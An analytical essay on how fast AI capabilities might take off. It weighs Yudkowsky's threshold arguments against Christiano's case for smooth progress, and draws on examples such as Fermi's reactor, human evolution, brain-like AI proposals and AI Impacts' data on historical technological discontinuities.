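The funding figures are therefore strong evidence against a sudden rise in total spending, but people could still suddenly change how they use the computing power they already own. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. A government that gathered all the world's AI computing power into one project would have seven to ten times as much as OpenAI had, an increase that would take OpenAI about two years at its current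 pace. Epoch AI also found that final training runs use only a minority of a company's research computing power, so a company could make one run much larger by stopping its other experiments.

Restrictions could build up a larger reserve of computing power. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for OpenAI's early strategy of developing AI soon, partly to avoid such a build-up. It does not fully endorse this case, but notes that a ban on large training runs would leave more and more computing power available for the first run after the ban ended. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a two-year ban would end with nearly seven times as much computing power as at the start. The first large training run afterwards could then jump in size without a surge in spending that year, because companies would already have bought the chips.

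## Could AI jump however much is spent on it?

Yudkowsky argued that AI could jump however much is spent on it, because some jumps come from the nature of a problem and not from neglect. A machine may do almost nothing useful until it crosses some threshold, and then do a great deal. More money would get it to the threshold sooner but wouldn't make the jump gradual, so the AI industry's large budgets would offer little protection against a fast takeoff.

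### Thresholds

Two of the main examples in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of their September chat, are the first nuclear reactor and the first aeroplane. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. Adding uranium raised k because each neutron was then more likely to hit an atom before escaping.

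Suppose that 100 stray neutrons enter the pile in each generation. If k is below 1, the neutron level rises for a while and then settles at

neutrons per generation = 100 ÷ (1 − k)

The level settles at 1,000 neutrons when k = 0.9 and at 100,000 when k = 0.999. At k = 1.001 it never settles, and eventually doubles about every 700 generations until something stops it. Raising k from 0.997 to 0.999 only triples the level, but raising it by the same amount again, to 1.001, starts a chain reaction.

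*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the real figures for Fermi's pile. It reached k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi had calculated that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. A richer project could have stacked the bricks faster but would have needed just as many layers.

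The Wright brothers' *Flyer* of 1903 illustrates the same idea. The brothers had built earlier prototypes, but as Yudkowsky remarked, these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff relies on the assumption that a slightly worse AI has only slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky objected that a predecessor with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95% of the effect. How much it has depends on how the insights combine. If each adds the same amount, 19 give 95% of the final performance. If each multiplies performance by 1.5, 19 give two thirds of it, and if each multiplies performance by ten, they give a tenth. If the machine needs all 20 to work, it does nothing with 19.

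Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These are weaker examples than the pile, because customers tend to choose the same product even when its rivals are almost as good. They show that small technical differences can have large commercial effects, which is part of Yudkowsky's point, but they aren't evidence of a technical threshold.

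Christiano agreed that one missing ingredient often stops an individual AI project from working, but he didn't expect this at the state of the art, where the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. He also argued in 2018 that if general intelligence is very useful, designers will accept slow, expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but replied that somebody might then run the weak system on 100 times as much computing power, and the next few steps could take far less than five years.

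A physicist who understood the pile could also see the threshold coming, because the neutron level rose tenfold each time k came ten times closer to 1. Yudkowsky replies that Fermi knew how k depended on the bricks, whereas nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the same calculation for AI. He added that he didn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The pile shows that a smooth increase in inputs can have abrupt effects, but it doesn't show that AI works this way.

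### Returns on intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks whether intelligence has something like a k, since an AI that improves itself can use its new ability to look for further improvements. Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each round of improvement leads to a much smaller one. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because the AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

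The argument for a fizzle uses the same logarithmic curve that makes progress in large fields take so much work. Suppose an AI that puts in w units of work gains log(w) units of ability, then adds that gain to the work it puts into its next attempt. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first attempt yields 6.908 and the second 6.915, and later attempts yield almost the same as the second.

But research can speed up despite diminishing returns, if its results improve the researchers quickly enough. Transistor density took about two years to double while research effort grew by 7% a year, so each doubling needed about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose that computers did all the research, and that each doubling made them twice as fast. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 14 months and the third eight, and an unlimited number would fit into less than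 five years. Physical limits and slow factories would interrupt this long before then. Yudkowsky himself puts little weight on faster chips and expects better algorithms to matter more.

His evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brain size is also evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain would have shrunk. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzees', so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

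This is reasonable evidence against the steepest kinds of diminishing returns, but it doesn't give a value for k. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, evolution's steady pace may have depended on that increase, much as the chip industry's depended on hiring more researchers. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that the benefits of size had levelled off.

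Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving mind will either get stuck or break through into very rapid improvement, with only a narrow range in between. In the 2021 chat, Christiano objected to the speed of the breakthrough. He argued that if machines get steadily better at AI research, they should overtake human researchers when they are about as fast as humans, doubling AI's abilities in roughly a year. He saw no reason for this to happen only once they could double those abilities in ten seconds. He thought AI might first make all AI research twice as fast, then double the speed of research again after six months, and again after another three. This would also lead to runaway improvement within a year, but people would have seen the first, slower steps.

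### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans are Yudkowsky's most important example because they are the only known case of general intelligence. They separated from chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky put the overlap in brain "technology" at 95% or more. Yet chimpanzees have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

Natural selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a modest number. The brains it produced were adapted to chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but they could also learn chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. Yudkowsky inferred that some small changes to a mind give it a huge range of abilities at once. If such changes exist, AI researchers could come across one too.

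Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected for usefulness in this sense, because chimpanzees hardly needed technology or science to survive and reproduce. In human technology too, features nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly, while the features people care about improve steadily. Evolution also can't look ahead, and it rewards individuals more than groups, so it did little to favour an ape that passed on knowledge mainly to the benefit of others. Because usefulness had been neglected, a simple change could improve it enormously. AI developers aim at usefulness from the start, so Christiano expected them to find such changes earlier and in smaller steps.

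Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. It explains why the human case might differ from AI, but it doesn't show that a smooth path to general intelligence exists. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change with vast effects, so such changes are possible. This seems right, but Christiano needs only the weaker claim that people looking for useful systems will probably find some less general ones first. The language models that companies now sell are good evidence for that.

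The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted that evolution may have had the wrong target, but doubted that human researchers would do much better. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them in 1969. Ngo also asked whether anybody would have predicted huge benefits from teaching and imitation among chimpanzees without seeing a species that relied on them. Developers also shape a neural network's abilities only indirectly. They choose a task they can measure, let an automatic training process improve the network on it, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other tasks. They may therefore spend years improving the wrong thing, as evolution may have, while the potential gains from a better idea grow.

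Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims and put rough odds on each. He gave a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. If the two are independent, there is a 15% chance that both hold. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments were speculative and left out most of the relevant considerations.

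Part of the human jump may also be unrepeatable. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humanity's advantage comes mostly from large populations sharing knowledge through language, and much less from individual intelligence. A small gain in how accurately people copied skills could have made that sharing much more valuable. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten generations of learners, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. The formula is 1 ÷ (1 − accuracy), the same as for the neutron level in the pile.

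AI systems already learn from what people have written down, so they can't gain the same advantage by discovering culture for the first time. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way past this threshold. AI systems could copy skills perfectly from one to another, which people can't do, and they might cross other thresholds that humans haven't reached. A counterargument in the same paper is that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than all the rest. Nobody has a good way to settle this with only one species as evidence.

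### What do bridges and ships have to do with AI?

Christiano's side also relied on the history of technology, including AI Impacts' research on discontinuities in measures such as bridge length and ship size. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why this history should bear on AI. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person on a modest computer. Its existence is a fact about computation, so a world that contains it shouldn't have more sudden increases in bridge length than a world that doesn't.

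Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part, answered with the law of large numbers. The historical record covers a vast range of ideas, including ideas in computer science. With thousands or millions of people contributing, progress has usually come from enough separate discoveries to average out. So an algorithm that caused an unprecedented leap without any cruder predecessors would be rare. Shulman already expected AI to accelerate wildly once it began to improve its own hardware and software, and he saw no need to assume a second "miracle" at exactly the same time.

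If leaps of this size came at random about once in 50 years, the chance of one starting in any particular two-year period would be about 4%. But if a leap sets off the takeoff, as Yudkowsky supposes, the two would necessarily coincide. Shulman partly allowed for this by noting that a milestone is unusually likely to fall during a burst of easy progress, though he thought most milestones would still fall outside one. His answer also depends on AI discoveries being similar in size to earlier ones.

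Cotra answered part of Bensinger's objection by narrowing the historical claim. Examples such as bridges were meant to show how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology many people are already working hard to improve, not to predict how powerful AI will eventually become. Christiano expects smooth progress only in the measures those people care about. The first powered flight greatly increased the height an aeroplane could reach, but hardly anyone was competing on height. It made no immediate difference to the cost of travelling a mile, which a whole industry was trying to reduce. On this view, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, and it made little immediate difference.

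Christiano applied the same reasoning to chimpanzees, arguing that neglected measures jump while popular ones improve steadily. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which measure matters before the jump happens. Afterwards, both defenders and critics of smooth progress can nearly always find a measure that fits their view.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He compared it to standing at the dawn of humanity and using how high various species could fly to calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. Cotra pressed him on a possible inconsistency. He seemed open to the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, so she suggested he should also be open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. Yudkowsky replied that familiar ingredients can cross a threshold too, since the *Flyer* didn't need a new kind of steel to be the first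 aeroplane that flew.

### Why was it so hard to agree on a bet?

Christiano and colleagues spent hours looking for events that would show which view was right early enough to matter. They found several candidates, but neither side ruled any of them out.

| Observation | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Someone spends $10 trillion on training one model | Christiano's |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's |
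| AI can fully replace programmers, but investment in improving it is still small | Yudkowsky's |
| A small team's idea achieves more than a fourfold increase in computing power would, on a problem many people work on | Yudkowsky's |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output grows 7% a year | Yudkowsky's, weakly |

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is the one candidate that has clearly come up. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026, with no sign of sustained 7% growth. Christiano had given this order of events about a one in three chance. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if AGI came within five years and 65% if it took longer, and he doubted that AI would noticeably speed up growth before then. By these estimates, the proof should shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of two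 at most. Christiano also said a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because it was unclear how closely formal mathematics was tied to economically useful work.

The fourfold test would be more informative. Christiano was surprised to find that in 2017 the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, had matched the previous best English–German translation with about a hundredth of the computing power. For English–French, it needed about a tenth. He counted this as evidence against his view, but expected such gains to shrink as fields grew, until even a fourfold gain would be very surprising. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's. He also doubted that companies would publish the data needed to measure them, since few would retrain an expensive model just to make a fair comparison.

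Revenue turned out to be a poor test of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold back early AI's earnings, so he thought a system could be close to ending the world without having affected the economy much. Christiano had forecast steady growth in Codex's revenue. Yudkowsky could bet against that, but he had no alternative forecast. He said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

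Cotra suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would rise faster than the trend over two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break in a trend, and thought that popular benchmarks would often stay on trend because developers aim at them. Each side also believed that its own view fitted the present world well. Both would predict numbers close to the existing trend, so they would make similar forecasts despite their different theories.

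Christiano thought Yudkowsky was being unfair when he claimed that events kept surprising people like Christiano but didn't say in advance what would happen. He also foresaw a similar problem on his own side. He guessed that no measure people were already tracking would jump, but that Yudkowsky would point to new applications nobody had thought to measure. Christiano would then reply that those applications weren't worth much, or that nobody had tried hard to build them before.

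## Can a neglected approach sit inside a crowded field?

A crowded field can contain approaches that hardly anyone is working on. AI attracts enormous sums, but most of the money goes into large language models (LLMs). A commenter on the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky argued that this makes Christiano's prediction of smooth progress hard to test. Suppose a small group builds AGI with a new method, which the commenter called Technology X. A defender of smooth progress could say the jump was no surprise because few people were working on Technology X, even though AI as a whole was crowded. If AGI arrives gradually instead, the same defender can say that the size of the AI industry made this likely.

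Past inventions are just as easy to explain away. When the Wright brothers started, few people were building heavier-than-air machines, but quite a few were building balloons and airships, so whether aviation was neglected depends on whether we count them. Similarly, a successful software startup may have been the only company working on its particular problem, even though the software industry was crowded.

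Narrower fields should progress less smoothly, which answers part of this objection. If a field makes 5,000 discoveries a year, with the same spread of sizes as in the earlier averaging example, its yearly progress varies by about 3%. If that field is divided into 1,000 subfields with five discoveries each, progress in each subfield varies by about 100%. Both figures are correct, so there is no need to decide which boundary is the real one.

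The commenter accepted this but asked how to weigh the subfields. The Manhattan Project had enormous effects, though it might look like a modest step if we average over every kind of military technology. If one of the 1,000 subfields accounts for 30% of the field's value, a typical swing in that subfield moves the whole field by 30%. Averaging therefore helps only if no single subfield matters that much.

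Christiano's main reply was to define the field by its task rather than its method. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the state of the art on something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He thought this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. For algorithms, he guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps, and less on the problems they care about most.

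This makes the prediction testable, because a forecaster can name the task in advance. But a jump no longer counts as an exception just because Technology X had a small budget, so the prediction now depends on how rarely cheap newcomers have beaten expensive incumbents. Even if a crowded field sees only one such upset a century, there is about a 10% chance of one in the next ten years, and one would be enough to make takeoff fast.

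The commenter also doubted that economic history could settle the matter, arguing that if physicists thought a particle collider might create a black hole, nobody would be reassured that it cost only a tiny fraction of world output. Christiano answered that he was predicting how AI's performance would grow, not claiming that AI was safe. His answer seems fair, because economic records show how often cheap methods suddenly beat expensive ones, even though a project's cost is a poor guide to its danger.

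### How much warning would a new approach give?

Christiano thinks new approaches usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention to a new approach until it overtakes the established one. In a large field, he expects people to notice it and invest heavily well before then. His examples include solar power, digital computers and self-driving cars.

Suppose an old approach performs at a level of 100 and improves by 20% a year, while a new one starts at 1 and triples every year. The gap closes by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5 each year, so

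years until crossover = log(100 ÷ 1) ÷ log(3 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 5

| Year | Old approach | New approach | Best available | Rise in the best over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 173 | 27 | 173 | 20% |
| 4 | 207 | 81 | 207 | 20% |
| 5 | 249 | 243 | 249 | 20% |
| 6 | 299 | 729 | 729 | 193% |
| 7 | 358 | 2,187 | 2,187 | 200% |

The best available performance grows by 20% a year until the crossover and triples every year after that, so its growth rate changes but its level never jumps. Someone who measured it only once a year would see about six years of progress at the old rate between year 5 and year 6. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity of about five years, which is too small for the group to report.

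An observer who notices the new approach when it reaches a tenth of the old one's level gets about 2.5 years of warning (log(10) ÷ log(2.5)). One who notices only when it reaches half the old one's level gets nine months.

Attention can also shorten the warning time. If investors put in a lot of money once the new approach reaches a tenth of the old level, and it then improves tenfold every year, the crossover comes after 13 months instead of 30. So if people invest early, as Christiano expects, surprises are less likely, but everyone has less time to prepare.

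A smooth crossover doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Suppose the existing world economy grows by 3% a year, and a new technology adds output that starts tiny and multiplies by a fixed factor every year, without any jumps. If the factor is three, world output slightly more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If the factor is four, output grows by only about two thirds in those four years, and the takeoff is fast.

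Secrecy can hide the crossover, just as it can hide steady progress in a neglected field. Developers who say nothing until year 6 can announce a level of 729 when the best known level is 299. Christiano thought most apparent leaps of this kind already came from large private projects, such as a team doing 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. He believed such surprises were becoming rarer.

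The amount of warning also depends on what we measure. A method may beat its rivals in the laboratory years before anyone can sell it, because a product needs a user interface, reliability and often a regulator's approval. Dangerous AI might not need any of these. If a method overtakes its rivals in the laboratory two years before it does so commercially, an observer who follows sales and expects 2.5 years of warning has only about six months.

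The model breaks down completely if the new approach does nothing until it is finished. Another commenter suggested algorithms as an example. Insertion sort, which places each item in turn among those already sorted, needs about 250 billion comparisons on average to sort a million items. Merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, needs about 20 million. There is no obvious half-finished merge sort that takes an intermediate time. But John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, the same year that Konrad Zuse wrote down insertion sort, so people hadn't spent decades relying on the slow method. Christiano thought researchers typically find a fairly good algorithm early and improve it slowly afterwards.

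### Horses and automobiles

The pseudonymous writer Gwern used horses as an example to argue against extrapolating from existing methods. Breeders had made horses about a quarter faster since the mid-1800s. Someone who forecast the future of transport from this steady improvement, and invested in buggy-whip makers, would have missed the automobile.

Christiano agreed that automobiles replaced horses, and said he expects AI to replace human workers in much the same way. He admitted knowing little about the history, but thought the change was slow, with many bad automobiles on the road long before good ones. Another commenter replied that the bad automobiles made the eventual change more abrupt, because automobiles attracted little money while they were worse than horses, which left many cheap improvements for the companies that invested later.

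The dates support Christiano's view on the amount of warning. Carl Benz patented a motor car in 1886, and in 1908 Ford began selling the Model T, the first car that large numbers of ordinary Americans could afford. An investor who followed automobiles had more than twenty years to stop investing in horses, but one who followed only horse breeding would have seen nothing unusual until customers started to leave.

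A weakness of the crossover model is that it assumes the observer knows which newcomer will keep tripling. In 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars were all competing, and even a careful investor would have had trouble picking the winner. If ten approaches reach a tenth of the old one's level for every one that eventually overtakes it, a newcomer at that level has only a 10% chance of overtaking. The observer then has to watch all ten or accept many false alarms.

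A crossover also doesn't always speed up progress. Chip designers have kept transistors shrinking by adopting a series of new techniques, each of which works for a while and then reaches its limits. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Gwern's version of this idea, in which progress consists of stacked S-shaped curves and stops if the next curve doesn't arrive. On this view, a new approach that arrives as the old one levels off may just continue the trend. It increases the growth rate only if it arrives while the old approach is still improving, or improves much faster than the old one did.

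### Could brain-like AI overtake language models?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like the human brain, expects almost no warning before superintelligence arrives. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that LLMs will never become superintelligent, but that AI with a more brain-like learning method eventually will. A small team using such a method could go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence before the rest of the world noticed.

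Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It contains about 100 million units with much the same structure, and Byrnes thinks they run a single learning algorithm that starts with almost no built-in knowledge. The human genome is also too small to specify a very complicated design, yet the resulting brain is general enough to do science, as Yudkowsky had stressed. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple method for general intelligence that nobody has yet worked out.

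Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level. He thinks going from its first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. His estimate of when AGI will arrive is much less precise, at 5 to 25 years.

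Brain-like AI is neglected compared with LLMs, but Byrnes says researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm. His argument therefore doesn't depend on easy discoveries, at least until someone finds the central idea. It is closer to Yudkowsky's threshold argument, because most of the work comes before the system can do anything remarkable.

Byrnes expects this pattern because of how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs become useful early by imitating human writing, but he thinks this leaves them stuck near the limits of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. LLMs also make a new approach harder to notice,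 because it will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. In the crossover model, people might ignore the new approach until it had almost caught up.

Byrnes thinks such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare. He points to late inventions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, and to the decades researchers spent confused about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple way to do it. His main evidence is the cortex, which he thinks proves that important ideas about learning are still undiscovered.

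Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, and people to combine them with LLMs and run them on large computer clusters. He also expects somebody to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, using a much bigger machine, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

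This seems to be the best objection, because the big machines already exist. If the finished method needs one graphics card, a version that is 1,000 times less efficient needs 1,000 cards, which a well-funded startup can easily rent. That version should therefore show impressive results before researchers make the remaining thousandfold improvement in efficiency, which would take three years if efficiency improved tenfold every year. Byrnes can reply that inefficient versions won't work at any scale because they lack an essential part, but then his argument depends on that part existing.

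Greenblatt also questioned whether a simple method is quick to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research. He pointed out that Go programs took years to pass through the range of human ability, and estimated that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects worse returns for AI in general at the level of top human experts, and his figure implies roughly 40,000 times as much computing power over the same distance.

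How much these multiples would slow takeoff depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one graphics card, 300 times as much computing power is a small cluster. If it already uses most of the world's AI computing capacity, which has been growing 2.6-fold a year, a 300-fold increase would take about six years. So if Byrnes is right about the single card, the Go figures give little reason to expect a slow takeoff.

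Another participant argued that natural selection improves a brain in small steps, each useful by itself, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Copying a finished brain could therefore be more abrupt than evolving one. The participant who made the evolutionary argument also allowed that one of the small steps might have provided most of the value.

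Byrnes answered that he had never denied that worse versions would come first. He claimed only that they wouldn't do anything LLMs can't until the work was nearly finished, with perhaps 30 person-years left. This is hard to refute but also hard to support, because his estimate comes from his picture of how the brain works, not from any record of how long such projects take. A team of 15 could finish 30 person-years of work in two years. If the true figure were 3,000, the same team would need two centuries, and everyone else would have time to notice and join in.

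Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. They saw no reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, even if LLMs stop improving. That is a reason to think the breakthrough is less likely to come soon, but it has little bearing on how fast AI would advance afterwards.

### Why would a valuable approach stay neglected?

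Companies might neglect a promising approach even if they know about it, because they expect somebody else to collect the reward. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) models a scientist who divides a fixed amount of time between two technologies. People already use one of them, so the scientist can sell an improvement immediately. The other will become useful only if tastes or circumstances change, and by then another inventor may have improved on the scientist's version and taken the whole market.

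Acemoglu's example is cars. Until the early 2000s, nearly all research in the transport industry went into petrol vehicles, although many people expected alternatives to have a large market one day. Patents don't solve the problem, because a later inventor who improves on the work enough owes the original inventor nothing.

The model leaves several quantities open, so suppose that each project's chance of success is the square root of the share of time spent on it, that the alternative has a 50% chance of replacing the current technology, and that each improvement raises quality by 20%. The scientist's most profitable choice then differs from the one that would be best for society.

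| Chance that someone improves on the work before the second period | Time the scientist spends on the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12% |

If nobody else will improve on the work, the scientist makes the right choice. As rivals get faster, the scientist almost abandons the alternative, because someone will probably overtake the result before it earns anything. Society would still benefit, because the rival would build on that result. AI researchers improve on one another's work very quickly, so by this reasoning we should expect them to neglect methods that won't be useful for several years.

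The model explains neglect better than it explains sudden jumps. Every improvement in it is the same size, so a neglected technology doesn't leap ahead when it finally becomes useful. The model also assumes that the first inventor loses the market to the next one. A company that expected to stay ahead after inventing AGI would have a much stronger reason to work on unfashionable methods. Acemoglu also warns that even several cases where more variety would have led to better results don't show that it was the better choice beforehand.

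In this model, a more varied set of researchers is a partial remedy. Some will work on the alternative because they enjoy it, have the right skills or are unusually optimistic about it. The optimists may know something that is hard to explain to investors, so the approach can stay underfunded even though their optimism is reasonable.

### Are investors already funding the alternatives?

Investors have given large sums to several well-known optimists. In early 2026, three companies raised about $1 billion each. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, is building AI that understands three-dimensional space. AMI Labs, co-founded by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is developing systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence was founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero and wants AI to learn mainly from its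 own experience instead of human text. A year earlier, Safe Superintelligence had raised $2 billion while revealing very little about its methods.

The first three companies together raised about $3 billion, roughly 3% of the $100 billion or so that the AI industry is probably spending on research in 2026, and they will spread the money over several years. Christiano expected a rising technology to attract a significant fraction of the incumbent's investment well before overtaking it. 3% is small by that standard, but it may be reasonable for methods that are still far behind.

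These investments weaken the idea that nobody will fund an alternative to LLMs until it beats them. The companies raised the money with little or no revenue, which is better evidence that investors are far-sighted than Anthropic's ability to borrow against a popular product. But the founders' fame surely helped, and an unknown researcher with an equally good idea might not have raised a hundredth as much.

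The boundary problem also arises on a smaller scale, because Li, LeCun and Silver are pursuing different methods and Technology X may not be any of them. Money for systems that predict video doesn't make research on the cortex less neglected, except where the two share ideas or equipment. Safe Superintelligence's secrecy also makes it harder to tell which methods are funded.

Byrnes's scenario hardly depends on these sums. At $1 million per researcher per year, 30 person-years of work would cost $30 million, or 3% of what AMI Labs raised. More funding would make it more likely that somebody finds the central idea soon, but if Byrnes is right about how little work remains after that, it wouldn't make progress over the following two years much more gradual. If Greenblatt is right that weak versions will come first, well-funded companies are likely to build them and show them to investors, which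 will give other people advance warning of the new approach.

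## What does the history of technology show?

Technologies have jumped ahead often enough that forecasters can't dismiss the possibility, but the evidence that low investment causes the jumps is weak. AI Impacts has the largest collection of cases, and it measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. This history can help show whether poorly funded fields jump more than others, though Yudkowsky rejects it as a guide to AI.

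### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for numerical records and set aside the many for which they found no data or hadn't finished the work. That left 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

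Researchers compared each new record with the earlier trend, usually a straight line or an exponential curve. They called a jump robust if they judged it a clear break with a well-established trend.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, of which 39 were worth at least a century. Only 14 of those 39 were robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can break several records.

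| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of any man-made object | 227 |
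| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

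Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. The average rate was about 0.1% per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance of such a jump in a given trend in any decade. These jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. That is close to Christiano's guess that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on important problems in algorithms, though AI Impacts studied mostly physical technologies.

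All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because people suggested trends that they already suspected of containing jumps. If 5% of all trends contain a large jump, and people are ten times as likely to suggest one of those, they will suggest 500 trends with a jump for every 950 without, so 34% of the suggestions will contain one. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

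The number of known cases also grew as the search went on. AI Impacts had earlier verified only about five and described jumps of more than ten years as rare. Grace came to think such jumps were more common than that, though still not very common.

### Which measures jumped?

Jumps were most common in measures that didn't track the main purpose of what people were building. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as "product features", meaning desirable qualities of a usable thing, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Six other trends came close to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Together they had two discontinuities, both of less than 100 years.

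The averages exaggerate the difference between product features and other trends. Several overlapping records of building height count the same pyramids and towers more than once, and the size of British warships contributes well over a dozen discontinuities that disappear when measured against a steeper curve. Counting the trends with at least one discontinuity, instead of every discontinuity, avoids most of this problem. Thirteen of the 16 product features had at least one, compared with seven of the 22 other trends. But people may be better at noticing discontinuities in products, which would make the product trends they suggested more likely to contain one.

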